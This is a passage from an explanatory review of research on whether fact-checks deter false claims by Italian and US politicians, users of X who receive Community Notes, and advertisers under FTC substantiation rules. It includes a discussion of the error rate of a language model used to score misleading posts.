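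It is also unclear whether the politicians were worried about voters. Pagella Politica had only about 55,000 followers on Instagram in 2022 and fewer on Facebook and Twitter. Politicians from multi-member districts, whose re-election depends largely on where the party places them on its list, also improved. The study ended more than a year before the next general election, and politicians may respond differently during a campaign. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* sets out a theory in which politicians lie more as an election approaches, because they benefit more from lying and the fact-check may come too late.

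The researchers' other possible explanation is that the fact-check merely reminded the politician that somebody was watching, like a more forceful version of Nyhan and Reifler's letter. If so, a check on one politician should also make close colleagues more careful, since they are likely to hear about it. The researchers looked for this effect among members of the same party, the same party in the same chamber, and the same parliamentary committee. None of these groups made fewer false statements after a colleague was fact-checked.

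This is evidence against the idea that the prospect of a check deters politicians by itself, but it is stronger for committee colleagues than for party colleagues. Among committee colleagues, a fall in false statements of more than about a fifth is unlikely, given the margin of error. Party colleagues made only about 0.06 false statements a week to begin with, and the margin of error is wide enough that this number could have fallen by three-quarters.

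Colleagues might also have had little left to learn, because Pagella Politica had been checking politicians for nine years and the video advertisements were aimed at everyone around parliament. If the advertisements made all 55 politicians more careful, the study could not detect this, because it had no comparison group without the advertisements. In 2022 the researchers suggested that their estimate might be a lower bound on the effect of having fact-checkers at all. In 2026 they say only that it measures the effect of a negative fact-check where fact-checkers already exist.

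If a fact-check changes only what the checked politician says, the benefit is small. A reduction of 0.27 to 0.38 false statements a week for eight weeks comes to two or three fewer false statements per fact-check. Pagella Politica would then have to check many more politicians to improve political speech much more.

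## What politicians' records show and what being caught costs them

The two field experiments each followed politicians for a few months at most. American politicians have faced full-time fact-checkers since 2003. Since then, some have copied a fact-checker's correction almost word for word, and others have repeated a debunked claim hundreds of times. Their advertisements and speeches can't show what they would have said without fact-checkers, but these cases suggest why some politicians worry much more than others about a negative verdict.

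### Campaigns that prepare for a check

In October 2014 Scott Walker, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, ran a television advertisement saying his state ranked third in the Midwest for job growth "in the last year". PolitiFact Wisconsin rated this False. In a debate soon afterwards, Walker said the state had ranked third between July 2013 and July 2014, but fourth in the newer August figures. "He was parroting our statement," PolitiFact Wisconsin's editor, Greg Borowski, told the American Press Institute for its report *Fact Check This*.

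Walker replaced a false claim with a true one and volunteered a less flattering figure, which is the response fact-checkers hope for. He also had unusually good reason to expect another check, because PolitiFact Wisconsin had already examined 24 claims about jobs that year and rated 15 of them Mostly False or worse.

Many campaigns try to catch such errors before a journalist does. Neil Newhouse, a Republican pollster who tests the wording of advertisements, told the institute that researchers and lawyers, whom he called "nitpickers", have to approve each line before he can test it. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign assigned a deputy press secretary to answer fact-checkers. Brooks Jackson, the founder of FactCheck.org, recalled a presidential candidate's adviser asking him "What's the right number?" after several news organisations disputed a count of an opponent's votes. Nyhan and Reifler quote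 another Republican consultant, Rick Wilson, who complained in 2014 of "less and less latitude for B.S. in ads these days".

Fact-checking doesn't explain all of this care. Television stations can refuse inaccurate advertisements from outside groups, so those groups would need lawyers and researchers anyway. The consultants also have an interest in describing their work as careful, and none of them counted the false claims their campaigns had dropped.

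An advertisement can also pass this kind of review and still mislead. Newhouse said that if an advertisement accurately criticises an opponent for a few votes, the campaign has no duty to mention the times the opponent voted the other way. "Let the other guy do that," he said. A campaign that follows his advice will make fewer false statements but may rely more on omission.

### Asking British politicians for corrections

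The British charity Full Fact publishes verdicts and also asks politicians to correct their claims. In 2025 it investigated the claim that the United Kingdom has the twelfth-largest "female health gap" in the world. The libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the Scottish government, two medical journals and some MPs then issued corrections, a response that Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* calls almost unprecedented. SMK's *Campaign of the Year*, an account of Full Fact's campaign on parliamentary corrections, reports that MPs who are not ministers have been able to correct the official record of Parliament since April 2024. Ministers could already do so.

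Many MPs still don't correct their errors in the parliamentary record. Full Fact's *MPs who have not corrected the record* lists uncorrected claims from January 2022 to April 2026. Nine MPs are listed for misstating the number of patients on health service waiting lists. People often confuse that number with the number of cases, which is higher because one patient can be waiting for several treatments. Wes Streeting is listed for this error in November 2023 and again in February 2025, when he was health secretary. Even a promise to correct an error may not lead to a correction. Full Fact's *Have the Conservatives forgotten their promise to correct the record?* describes a mistake that the party acknowledged after a letter from the statistics regulator but had still not corrected in the parliamentary record.

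The list doesn't show how often MPs comply, because it leaves out those who do. Some of the errors are trivial. David Lammy, for example, cited the wrong paragraph of the Ministerial Code. An MP who quietly stops using a false figure also stays on the list, even though the fact-check has deterred them from repeating it. Admitting a mistake in public is probably more embarrassing than dropping the claim, so the list may make MPs look less responsive than they are.

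### Claims repeated after a negative verdict

Newhouse, who described the nitpickers, was Mitt Romney's pollster in 2012. CBS News' *Romney Pollster* reports that when fact-checkers criticised Romney's advertisements about Obama's welfare policy, Newhouse replied that "we're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers". The campaign considered these advertisements its most effective to date, according to HuffPost's *Mitt Romney Campaign*.

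Newhouse's two accounts are compatible. He told the American Press Institute that a fact-check "doesn't mean a damn thing" unless an opponent runs it in a television advertisement often enough for voters to remember. A campaign that thinks this way will fix an error when it loses nothing by doing so, but will keep a false claim that wins more votes than the fact-check loses.

Democrats have made the same calculation. A Democratic consultant told the institute, "We're not going to let fact-checkers write our ads anymore." In October 2014 The Washington Post gave Alison Lundergan Grimes, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Kentucky, four Pinocchios, the worst rating on its usual scale, for saying that her rival had taken money from opponents of coal. About two weeks later she repeated the accusation in a new advertisement, speaking directly to the camera.

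Some campaigns disagree with the fact-checker. In 2012 FactCheck.org criticised Obama's advertisements about jobs sent overseas by companies in which Romney's investment firm, Bain Capital, had invested. Obama's deputy campaign manager sent a six-page letter defending them, and FactCheck.org stood by its verdict. "You just decide the fact-checker is wrong," one campaign adviser said. The dispute was over how long Romney had been in charge at Bain, and after eleven columns on the subject, the Post's fact-checker wrote that there was "considerable room for interpretation". A politician who believes a claim and can find some evidence for it may not see a negative verdict as being caught.

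Donald Trump is the extreme case. In December 2018 the Post created the "Bottomless Pinocchio" for claims that had received three or four Pinocchios and that a politician had repeated at least 20 times. Fourteen of Trump's claims qualified immediately, and no other serving elected official had any that did, according to Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018). Mediaite's *Trump Tells 10 False Claims on His Way Out the Door* reports that by the end of his first term he had said 493 times, or about once every three days, that he had built the greatest economy in the history of the world.

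Kessler, Rizzo and Kelly (2021), in *Trump's false or misleading claims total 30,573 over 4 years*, report that Trump averaged about six false or misleading claims a day in his first year as president and 39 a day in his last. The Washington Post counted every repetition but did not count his true statements, so the total rises whenever he speaks more. On the day before the 2020 election, when he was campaigning across the country, he made 503 false or misleading claims. The increase therefore doesn't show that fact-checking made him less honest, or even that his statements became less accurate on average.

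Nyhan and Reifler warn against concluding from such cases that fact-checking doesn't work, because politicians might have made even more false claims without it. That is a fair point about politicians in general, but it's hard to believe that Trump expected to lose much from a claim he made 493 times.

### Whom fact-checkers choose to check

These examples also come mostly from presidents, presidential candidates and closely fought Senate races, because those are the politicians fact-checkers watch. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted how often PolitiFact rated each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Members averaged 0.38 ratings a year, or about one every two and a half years. Most received none, and a fifth of all members accounted for 90 percent of the ratings.

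Fact-checkers rated prominent members much more often. Party leaders received about two more ratings a year than other members, after the researchers accounted for party, media coverage, social media activity and other factors. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont received more ratings than all the members from 22 states combined. Vermont, Wisconsin and West Virginia have 2.5 percent of the US population, but their members received 23 percent of the ratings.

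Greene and colleagues found no sign that PolitiFact checked Republicans more often than Democrats. Their margin of error allows for a moderate gap, from about 0.09 fewer ratings a year for Republicans to 0.16 more, when the average was 0.38. They measured how often PolitiFact checked each member, but did not test whether it rated both parties' claims by the same standard.

PolitiFact checks party leaders more often, so a member who becomes a leader may collect more negative ratings without becoming less accurate. Comparisons between states can also mislead. Nyhan and Reifler point out that fact-checkers may set up in states where politicians already value accuracy, which would make fact-checking look more effective than it is, or in states where politicians are especially careless, which would make it look ineffective.

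A random sample of statements avoids much of this problem. Petrova (2025), in *What are legislators hiding when they scrub their social media history?*, describes a study by Siyuan Ma, Junyi Han and Wanrong Li, who sampled tweets by members of Congress from January 2019 to September 2020, drawing on more than 800,000 public tweets and nearly 30,000 deleted ones. Demonstrably false claims were rare in both groups, and members more often deleted tweets that mentioned their private lives or named other politicians. So there's little sign that members were mainly deleting falsehoods to escape fact-checkers. But false claims may have been rare because members feared a fact-check, or because they tweeted mostly about things nobody could check.

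### The language of Congress since 1879

If politicians have learned to avoid fact-checks by being vague, their language might have changed over the years. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, looked for a related change in 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They made a list of 49 words associated with evidence, such as "fact" and "proof", and another of 35 words associated with intuition, such as "guess" and "believe". A computer program then represented each word as a set of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. This let the researchers compare a whole speech with each list, even if it contained few of the listed words:

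score = similarity to the evidence words − similarity to the intuition words

The score peaked in 1975–76 and has since fallen steadily in both parties, reaching its lowest level in the most recent years. The decline remained when the researchers weighted every topic equally and when they accounted for changes in what words mean.

Fact-checkers can't have started this decline, because it began more than 25 years before FactCheck.org opened. If they had speeded it up, the score should have fallen faster once they became common. But a straight line from the mid-1970s onwards fits the scores closely, so a sharp change in the 2000s is unlikely. Even a sharp change could have had other causes. Aroyehun and colleagues found that greater polarisation between the parties predicted less evidence-based language afterwards, and they suggest that television coverage of Congress, which began in 1979,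 may also have changed how members speak. It is also possible that the decline would have been steeper without fact-checkers.

The score also doesn't measure vagueness. "I believe we gained 50,000 jobs" uses a word from the intuition list but is easy to check, while "The facts prove that our state is roaring back" sounds like evidence but leaves nothing to check. A study in Italy by Mattozzi and colleagues came closer to measuring vagueness.

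### What voters do with a verdict

Politicians who ignore fact-checkers may be right to expect little change in how voters feel about them. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight survey experiments during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and the improvement lasted, although it faded with time, but the effects on attitudes were "minuscule". Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues had found much the same in the 2016 campaign, when fact-checks of Trump corrected his supporters' beliefs without measurably changing how they felt about him.

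Voters can have good reasons for reacting this way. Someone who backs a candidate for their tax or abortion policy may accept that the candidate got a crime figure wrong and still prefer them to the opponent. Some voters may also judge honesty differently. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* describes a populist way of thinking in which politicians seem honest if they appear to say what they really feel, even if their claims are inaccurate. A False rating would do little damage to a politician whose supporters think like this.

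But fact-checks do damage some politicians' reputations. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) reports three studies using false claims about abortion, a subject on which people rarely change their minds. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of the politician who made the claim, but did not change their views on abortion policy. In the third study, the size of the reputational penalty depended on how familiar people already were with the politician. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that fact-checks can penalise a politician as long as the politician is not well known.

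This helps explain why the earlier experiments found so little. Most voters in 2016 had heard a great deal about Trump, so they learned little about him from one more false claim. If the first thing a voter learns about a state senator is that the senator made something up, the voter may know little else about the senator.

The researchers in these experiments showed participants a fact-check, but most voters never see one. If a negative fact-check lowered a candidate's support by 4 percentage points among people who saw it, and only 5 percent of voters did, the candidate would lose 0.2 points overall. If an opponent put the verdict in a television advertisement that half of voters saw, the loss would be 2 points, which could decide a close race.

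Opponents use fact-checkers' verdicts against politicians. In 2014 Evan Jenkins, a Republican in West Virginia, ran several advertisements quoting fact-checkers who had criticised Nick Rahall, a Democrat with 38 years in the House of Representatives. Jenkins won, but there's no way to tell how much the advertisements contributed. Politicians also use verdicts against each other in Congress. The American Press Institute found that members cited national fact-checks 80 times in floor speeches and debates in 2013 and 2014, and disputed a fact-checker's findings only three times.

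Campaigns don't always quote these verdicts fairly. One of Grimes's advertisements presented fact-checkers' criticisms as if they were all about her opponent, Mitch McConnell. According to the American Press Institute, three of the articles had criticised claims from both campaigns, and the phrase "shaky claims" referred to Obama and to candidates in an earlier election. If a rival can make almost anyone look like a liar by quoting selectively, accuracy protects politicians less, and they have less reason to give up a useful false claim.

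### When dubious posts attract attention

False claims can also bring rewards, such as attention, which researchers can measure. Biswas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Political Elites in the Attention Economy*, studied about 4 million tweets and 490,000 Facebook posts by US state legislators from 2020 and 2021. They labelled a post "low-credibility" if it linked to a website known for publishing misleading information, and counted its interactions, such as likes, comments and shares. The table gives the median number of interactions per post.

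| Legislators and platform | All posts | Low-credibility posts |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans on Twitter | 6 | 20 |
| Republicans on Facebook | 101 | 239 |
| Democrats on Twitter | 8 | 4 |
| Democrats on Facebook | 58 | 78.5 |

These differences might come from the subject of a post, its timing or its author, so the researchers matched low-credibility posts with similar posts that linked to other websites. They compared how often each kind did unusually well, which meant beating the legislator's median over the previous two weeks by more than 10 interactions on Twitter or 100 on Facebook.

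After matching, low-credibility posts by Republicans were still more likely to do unusually well on both Facebook and Twitter. Low-credibility posts by Democrats were less likely to do so on Facebook, despite their higher median in the table, and showed no clear difference on Twitter.

The Twitter result for Republicans depends largely on 40 people, who posted 6,660 of the 6,848 low-credibility tweets. A tweet that links to an unreliable website also may not make a false claim. The researchers did not separate legislators who endorsed an article from those who debunked it, and they counted angry reactions along with approving ones.

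Lin (2025) argues in *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds* that attention, though not the same as votes, can lead to more news coverage and perhaps more support, which gives politicians a reason to post false information. Fact-checking can deter them only if the expected penalty is larger than this reward.

### Who has the most to lose

A negative verdict probably does the most harm to a little-known candidate in a close race whose opponent can afford to advertise it, and the least to a famous politician with loyal supporters. Yet fact-checkers spend most of their time on famous politicians, partly because these politicians reach more people.

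Suppose a little-known legislator would lose 20 units of support if caught making a false claim, and a party leader would lose 2. If the legislator has a 0.1 percent chance of being caught and the leader has a 5 percent chance, their expected losses per false claim are 0.02 and 0.1 units. The leader has more reason to be careful, despite losing far less when caught. If fact-checkers raised the legislator's chance of being caught to 1 percent, the legislator's expected loss would be 0.2 units, twice the leader's.

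Little-known politicians may also have the most to gain from a false claim, because one popular post can introduce them to more people than months of ordinary campaigning. But Greene and colleagues found that PolitiFact checks members of Congress more often when they get more news coverage, so a legislator whose false claim attracts enough attention may no longer be obscure enough to avoid being checked.

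## What social media users do after a public correction

Fact-checkers rarely check obscure legislators, but a Community Note can appear under anybody's post on X. A user whose post receives one must decide whether to delete the post and what to post in the following weeks. Researchers have mostly studied deletions, partly because they are easy to count. Later posts are better evidence of whether corrections make people more accurate, and the largest study of them found no improvement.

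### Whether authors delete the post

X shows a proposed note to the public only if its helpfulness score, which depends on other users' ratings, reaches 0.40. In *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Information Systems Research), Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Huaxia Rui used this cutoff to estimate how public notes affected whether users deleted their posts.

A regression discontinuity design can estimate whether displaying a note leads users to delete their posts. It compares posts whose notes score just above and just below 0.40, the cutoff for making a note public. A post whose note scores 0.41 should be much like one whose note scores 0.38, except that readers can see the first note. Comparing all posts with and without public notes would be biased, because a high-scoring note probably sits under a more obviously false post, which the user might have deleted anyway. If users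 were reacting only to how bad their posts were, deletions would rise smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump at 0.40 suggests that displaying the note caused the extra deletions. The estimate applies to posts near the cutoff, and users who post flagrant falsehoods may react differently.

The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts from June to August 2024 and from January to February 2025. Users were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if the note correcting it was public than if only the volunteers who write and rate notes could see it. Verified users were especially quick to delete their posts.

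Gao and his co-authors attribute the deletions mainly to concern about reputation. In a conference version of the paper, Gao, Zhang and Rui (2025) add that users seemed to care more about people who had already engaged with the post than about those who might come across it. But a public note may also be how users first learn of the mistake, so some may delete a post because the note convinces them, and others because it embarrasses them. The cutoff can't separate these two reasons, since both begin when the note appears.

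Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used the same cutoff on 36,136 posts and found that a public note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3 percent. That figure is about three times the effect that Gao and his co-authors found, but it exaggerates the difference because it measures odds, the number of posts deleted divided by the number left up. An earlier version of the paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), reported that users had deleted 9.8 percent of posts without a public note and 17.3 percent of posts with one. If the share starts at 9.8 percent, a 94.3 percent rise in the odds brings it to about 17.4 percent, which makes deletion 78 percent more likely.

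That is still well above a 32 percent increase, which would raise the share from 9.8 to only about 13 percent. The studies cover different periods, with posts in the second dating from October 2022 to June 2024. They may also have counted deletions over different lengths of time. Chuai and colleagues knew only whether a post had disappeared by the time they collected their data, not when. Notes on posts deleted early may never have gathered enough ratings to reach 0.40, which would make the effect of public notes look smaller than it is.

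On either estimate, most authors leave the post up. A public note leads to three to eight extra deletions per hundred posts, and more than 80 of the hundred remain. An author who deletes a post also removes the claim without correcting it, so people who believed it don't learn that it was false, and newcomers to the author's profile see neither the post nor the note.

A note does more to limit how far a post spreads. Chuai and colleagues found that reposts fell by 61.2 percent once a note appeared, compared with similar posts. In an independent audit, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated a fall of 46.1 percent in spring 2023, close to Chuai and colleagues' estimate for the same months. But the median public note appeared about 18 hours after the post, when most of the reposting was over. Over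 the first 36 hours, notes cut reposts by only 14.9 percent on average, so someone who posts a false claim to get attention still gets most of it.

### What authors post afterwards

In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and four weeks after a correction. Of the 57,935 events they studied, 29,049 were posts that received a public note, and 28,886 were similar posts whose proposed notes never became public.

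The researchers gave each comparison post an imaginary correction time. If a note appeared 20 hours after the corrected post, they set the imaginary correction 20 hours after the matching comparison post. This matters because people get notes only when they post, so notes tend to follow busy spells. Posting would often fall after a busy spell even without a note, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that fall would look like an effect of the note.

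For the main estimate, the researchers used difference-in-differences and looked only at the first public note each author received, leaving out authors who received another within four weeks. They counted original posts but not replies or reposts. The table shows the estimated effect of a note on all accounts and on the quarter whose posts had looked most misleading in the four days before the note.

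| Accounts and outcome | Period after the note | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: original posts | 4 weeks | −0.1% | −2.7% to +2.6% |
| All: misleading posts | 4 days | +3.8% | −0.7% to +8.4% |
| Most misleading quarter: original posts | 4 weeks | +10.2% | +3.6% to +17.2% |
| Most misleading quarter: misleading posts | 4 weeks | +8.3% | +0.9% to +16.2% |
| Other three-quarters: original posts | 4 weeks | −1.2% | −4.5% to +2.1% |

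The first interval excludes a fall in posting of more than 2.7 percent. The corrected users averaged about 48 original posts a week, so a note is unlikely to have reduced that by more than one or two posts. The second interval excludes a fall in misleading posts of more than 0.7 percent, at least over the first four days.

These limits assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the note. If they could diverge after the note by as much as they ever did before it, the data would be consistent with a fall in posting of up to about 10 percent in the first week and 19 percent in the fourth. The estimates are close to zero in every statistical model the researchers used.

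The researchers also found no significant change in posting after a second, third, fourth or fifth note, or after later notes, which they analyzed together. Many of the corrected users had good reason to expect another note. About 14 percent got one within four weeks of the first, and 35.5 percent did within six months. Just over a third of the corrected accounts received more than three-quarters of all the public notes in the data.

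The data leave out anyone who closed their X account, because the researchers could study only accounts that still existed and were public when they collected the data. If a note drove some users to do this, the study would miss the strongest reaction. The earlier study by Chuai and colleagues found no sign that public notes led to more suspended or private accounts, but it did not test whether users closed their accounts.

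### How a language model judged the posts

The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, score about 2.6 million posts from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). The model did not search the web. They counted a post as misleading if it scored at least 0.86. To limit computation, they scored only posts from the four days on either side of each note, and extended this to four weeks for the most misleading quarter of accounts. If a user took a week to become more careful, the change would not show up in the overall result for misleading posts.

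The researchers tested the model on 2,159 claims rated by PolitiFact. It flagged as misleading 92 percent of the claims rated false or mostly false, but also 48 percent of those rated true or mostly true. Many of the posts it flags may therefore be accurate.

Errors like these can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose an author posts 20 false claims and 80 true ones, and the model errs as often as it did on PolitiFact's claims. It flags about 57 claims, 38 of which are true. If the author then stops making half of the false claims, the number flagged falls to about 47, a drop of only 16 percent. If the author replaces those false claims with true ones, the model wrongly flags some of the replacements, and the number flagged falls by only 8 percent.

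Even 8 percent would lie far outside the interval in the table, so the study is very unlikely to have missed an immediate halving of false claims. It could have missed a fall of a few percent. The model may make fewer mistakes on ordinary posts than on the mostly doubtful claims PolitiFact picks, in which case its errors would hide less of any fall.

The measure is also too broad to detect substitution. The researchers told the model to treat unverified claims presented as fact, and jokes that readers might take seriously, as signs of a misleading post. An author who replaced a false figure with a confident rumour could therefore look just as misleading as before. The researchers also checked whether authors began to word their posts less confidently, and found no significant change. But that check doesn't measure whether claims are verifiable, since someone can say with complete certainty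 that the country is in decline.

### Accounts that posted more

The most misleading quarter of accounts posted 10.2 percent more after their first note. The researchers tested 14 characteristics of accounts and their notes, which made a chance finding more likely, but this increase remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Misleading posts from these accounts rose 8.3 percent, but that result is less certain because it was not significant after a similar correction. The share of their posts that were misleading did not detectably change, so they seem to have posted more overall without becoming less accurate.

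The increase did hold up for misleading posts that were neither political nor very toxic, which rose by 11.9 percent. The rise in political or toxic ones was smaller and could easily be chance. Chuai and colleagues suggest that some users may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, like the governor in the earlier example, who lied about everything except crime when fact-checkers checked only crime. But they did not show that the two increases really differed, and these users may have just posted more of what they usually post.

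The researchers also suggest that users felt attacked and became defensive. The attention their posts received may also have encouraged them. Before matching, posts with public notes had a median of 432 reposts, against 258 for the rest. The researchers matched posts on the user's followers and the post's topic, among other things, but not on how widely the post had spread. Users whose posts have just spread widely may well post more, with or without a note, although it isn't obvious why this would happen only among the most misleading accounts.

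*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) gives some support to the attention explanation. It compared matched pairs of users in online communities where members rate each other's contributions. Users posted more often after either negative or positive ratings, and less often after getting no response. This suggests that ignoring bad contributions might work better than punishing them. Unlike these ratings of quality, though, a Community Note also gives reasons and evidence.

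### Studies that found a change

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Labels to Behaviors*, found that users wrote fewer posts after receiving a note but put about as much effort into each one as before. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, also describes a fall in posting, along with signs of more careful thought in the posts users still write.

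Different methods may explain part of this disagreement. According to *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Affect Audience and Author Responses?*, a related talk by Jingbo Hou, one of the same researchers, the team compared authors who had received a note with authors who got theirs later. If the authors still waiting for a note were not also in a busy spell, the team could have mistaken the end of a busy spell for an effect of the note. Chuai and colleagues avoided this by choosing comparison authors who had also just written a post that attracted a proposed note.

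The most encouraging evidence comes from professional fact-checks on Facebook. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 18 months that one of its researchers spent as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP, starting in December 2021. The team recorded which false stories the agency discussed, and compared those it checked with similar ones it didn't check. Fact-checking a story more than doubled the deletion of posts sharing it, and users who had posted a checked story became less likely to share misinformation.

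The comparison is imperfect. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reports that AFP left some stories unrated because it lacked definitive evidence, and people may hold on longer to claims that nobody can conclusively disprove. More importantly, Meta put a prominent label on posts rated False and showed them to fewer users, so Facebook's users may have been responding to lost reach as well as to the verdict. X's recommendation algorithm doesn't penalize posts with notes in this way.

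### Corrections from other users

In a 2021 field experiment, Mohsen Mosleh, Cameron Martel, Dean Eckles and David Rand replied with corrections to Twitter users who had shared false political news. According to Chuai and colleagues, the users' later reposts came from lower-quality sources and were more partisan and more toxic, but the posts they wrote themselves did not change.

The newer study counted only original posts, so Chuai and colleagues could not have seen whether a note also leads people to repost worse material. Reposting takes a single tap, so an angry or embarrassed user may do it with little thought about accuracy, but may have calmed down by the time they finish writing a new post.

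A Community Note may provoke less of this reaction than a reply from one opponent, because it comes from a group whose members often disagree. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging*. The people in the study had been exploring political information that was new to them before other users accused them of spreading misinformation. After direct replies, they withdrew towards sources they already agreed with, but the researchers found no such withdrawal after Community Notes. However, the study measured the variety of what people engaged with, which doesn't show whether their later posts were accurate.

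### What a note costs its author

Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, found no meaningful loss of followers among accounts whose posts received public notes. One would expect such a loss if notes damaged an author's standing. The study tracked daily follower counts for 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts, from a week before each post to two weeks after it, and compared posts with public notes to posts whose notes were not public or not yet public.

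People say in surveys that they would unfollow someone who spread misinformation, but they may follow an account because they like its politics or its jokes. Bobek and Pröllochs studied only accounts with more than 500 followers and left out the few with more than ten notes, so they can't say how a tenth or twentieth note affects followers, or whether very small accounts suffer more. A note may even help small accounts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites a 2023 study by Wirtschafter and Majumder in which accounts that received notes, particularly smaller ones, often gained followers.

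Authors seem to lose some attention after one of their posts receives a note. Zhou and colleagues found that audiences engaged less with an author's later posts, even those without notes, and that the loss was greater for less popular authors. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Chuai and colleagues also found fewer reposts and replies per post in the first week after a note. But an author may not notice a mild drop in engagement, or may not connect it with the note.

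### Why Italian politicians might respond differently

These results are hard to reconcile with those from Italy, where ten members of parliament made about half as many false statements after a negative fact-check. The politicians may have had more to lose than X users, who can be anonymous and don't need a party leader's approval to keep posting. Members of parliament speak under their own names and have rivals who are likely to quote the verdict.

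If reputation were the whole explanation, though, prominent accounts on X should have improved more than obscure ones. Chuai and colleagues found no significant difference in posting between accounts with many and few followers, or between verified and unverified accounts. They did not report the same comparison for accuracy, so prominent users may have posted as often as others but more carefully.

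The source of the correction may matter too. The Italian politicians heard from a professional fact-checker, while Community Notes come from strangers whom the user may dismiss as political opponents. Chuai and colleagues could not tell whether users accepted the notes on their posts, or even noticed them. People may take a professional verdict more seriously, or they may dislike losing reach. The Facebook results fit both explanations equally well.

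Differences between the studies may explain some of the contrast. An error-prone model scored the posts on X, whereas fact-checkers did the rating in Italy. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the Italian improvement. The study of X was better protected against it because it had a comparison group of thousands of users who had also just written doubtful posts. The real gap between politicians and ordinary users may therefore be smaller than it looks.

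### Users who never post the claim

All the studies of notes on X start with existing posts, so they cannot measure how many users the prospect of a note deters from posting. Suppose 100 users are each about to post a false claim, and 30 decide against it because a note might embarrass them. The other 70 post their claims, and seven of the posts receive public notes. A researcher then compares those seven users with some of the remaining 63. Everyone in the comparison either thought the risk worth taking or never considered it. The comparison leaves out the 30 deterred users, so its result would be the same if the notes had deterred nobody or 60 people.

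The experiment with direct corrections has the same gap, because its participants had already shared false news. The comparison authors on X also faced the threat of a note throughout, just as the unchecked politicians in Italy faced the threat of a fact-check.

A researcher would have to score a random sample of posts from before and after the notes existed to measure how much caution they created. X made the notes visible to the general public on 6 October 2022, but Elon Musk bought the company three weeks later, and the effect of the notes would be hard to separate from changes in its staff, rules and users. The notes reached users worldwide only in December, so a researcher could compare countries with and without them for about two months, but few notes appeared in that time and many users may not have known about them. Meta's change of system in the United States would be no easier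 to interpret, because the company introduced its notes as it was ending professional fact-checking there.

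## Advertisers and companies whose claims can be checked

Companies usually have more at stake in their wording than users of X do. They pay professionals to choose it, and a false claim can bring an investigation or a lawsuit. Since the early 1970s, American advertisers have also needed evidence for a factual claim before making it. If strict checking pushes speakers towards vague claims, advertising is a good place to look for that effect.

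### Proof before the advertisement runs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices advertising. In a paper for the FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), Keith Leffler and Raymond Sauer describe how the agency began requiring evidence for advertisers' claims. In 1970 it signalled that it would treat any product claim without supporting evidence as deceptive, which meant that an advertiser could break the rule with a true claim. It confirmed this principle two years later in a case against Pfizer, although Pfizer won.

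The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that a company making an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. How much evidence the company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider reasonable. An advertiser who says "tests prove" must have the tests. Evidence gathered later doesn't excuse the company, though the FTC may decide not to prosecute if the claim turns out to be true.

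The rule spares the FTC from proving a claim false, but it can make true claims more expensive. Suppose a true and specific claim is worth 8 to an advertiser and a vague boast is worth 6. If the necessary tests cost 3, the true claim is worth only 5 after testing, and even an honest advertiser will prefer the boast. For large companies the extra cost may be small. Whirlpool, Procter & Gamble, General Mills and Sears told the FTC that the programme had not significantly increased what they spent on substantiating claims. A small company might have to pay for tests it would not otherwise have run.

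### The exemption for puffery

Lawyers call a boast "puffery" if it is too vague or exaggerated to test. In a statement on deception, the FTC (1983) said it generally would not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. Tushnet (2019) quotes a legal treatise describing an advertiser's privilege "to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific".

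An order required the tyre maker Firestone to have proof for its safety claims. In 1989 the FTC advised that the order covered a claim that tests showed its tyres were 30 percent less likely to blow out, but not "Quality you can trust". A company with doubtful test results can therefore use a vague phrase like this instead without legal risk.

Courts justify the exemption by assuming that consumers ignore puffery. Tushnet objects that courts assume this without evidence, and that advertisers would be unlikely to pay for claims that don't sell anything. One of her examples is a dispute over sugar, which the FTC's *California and Hawaiian Sugar Company, et al* (1995) describes in detail.

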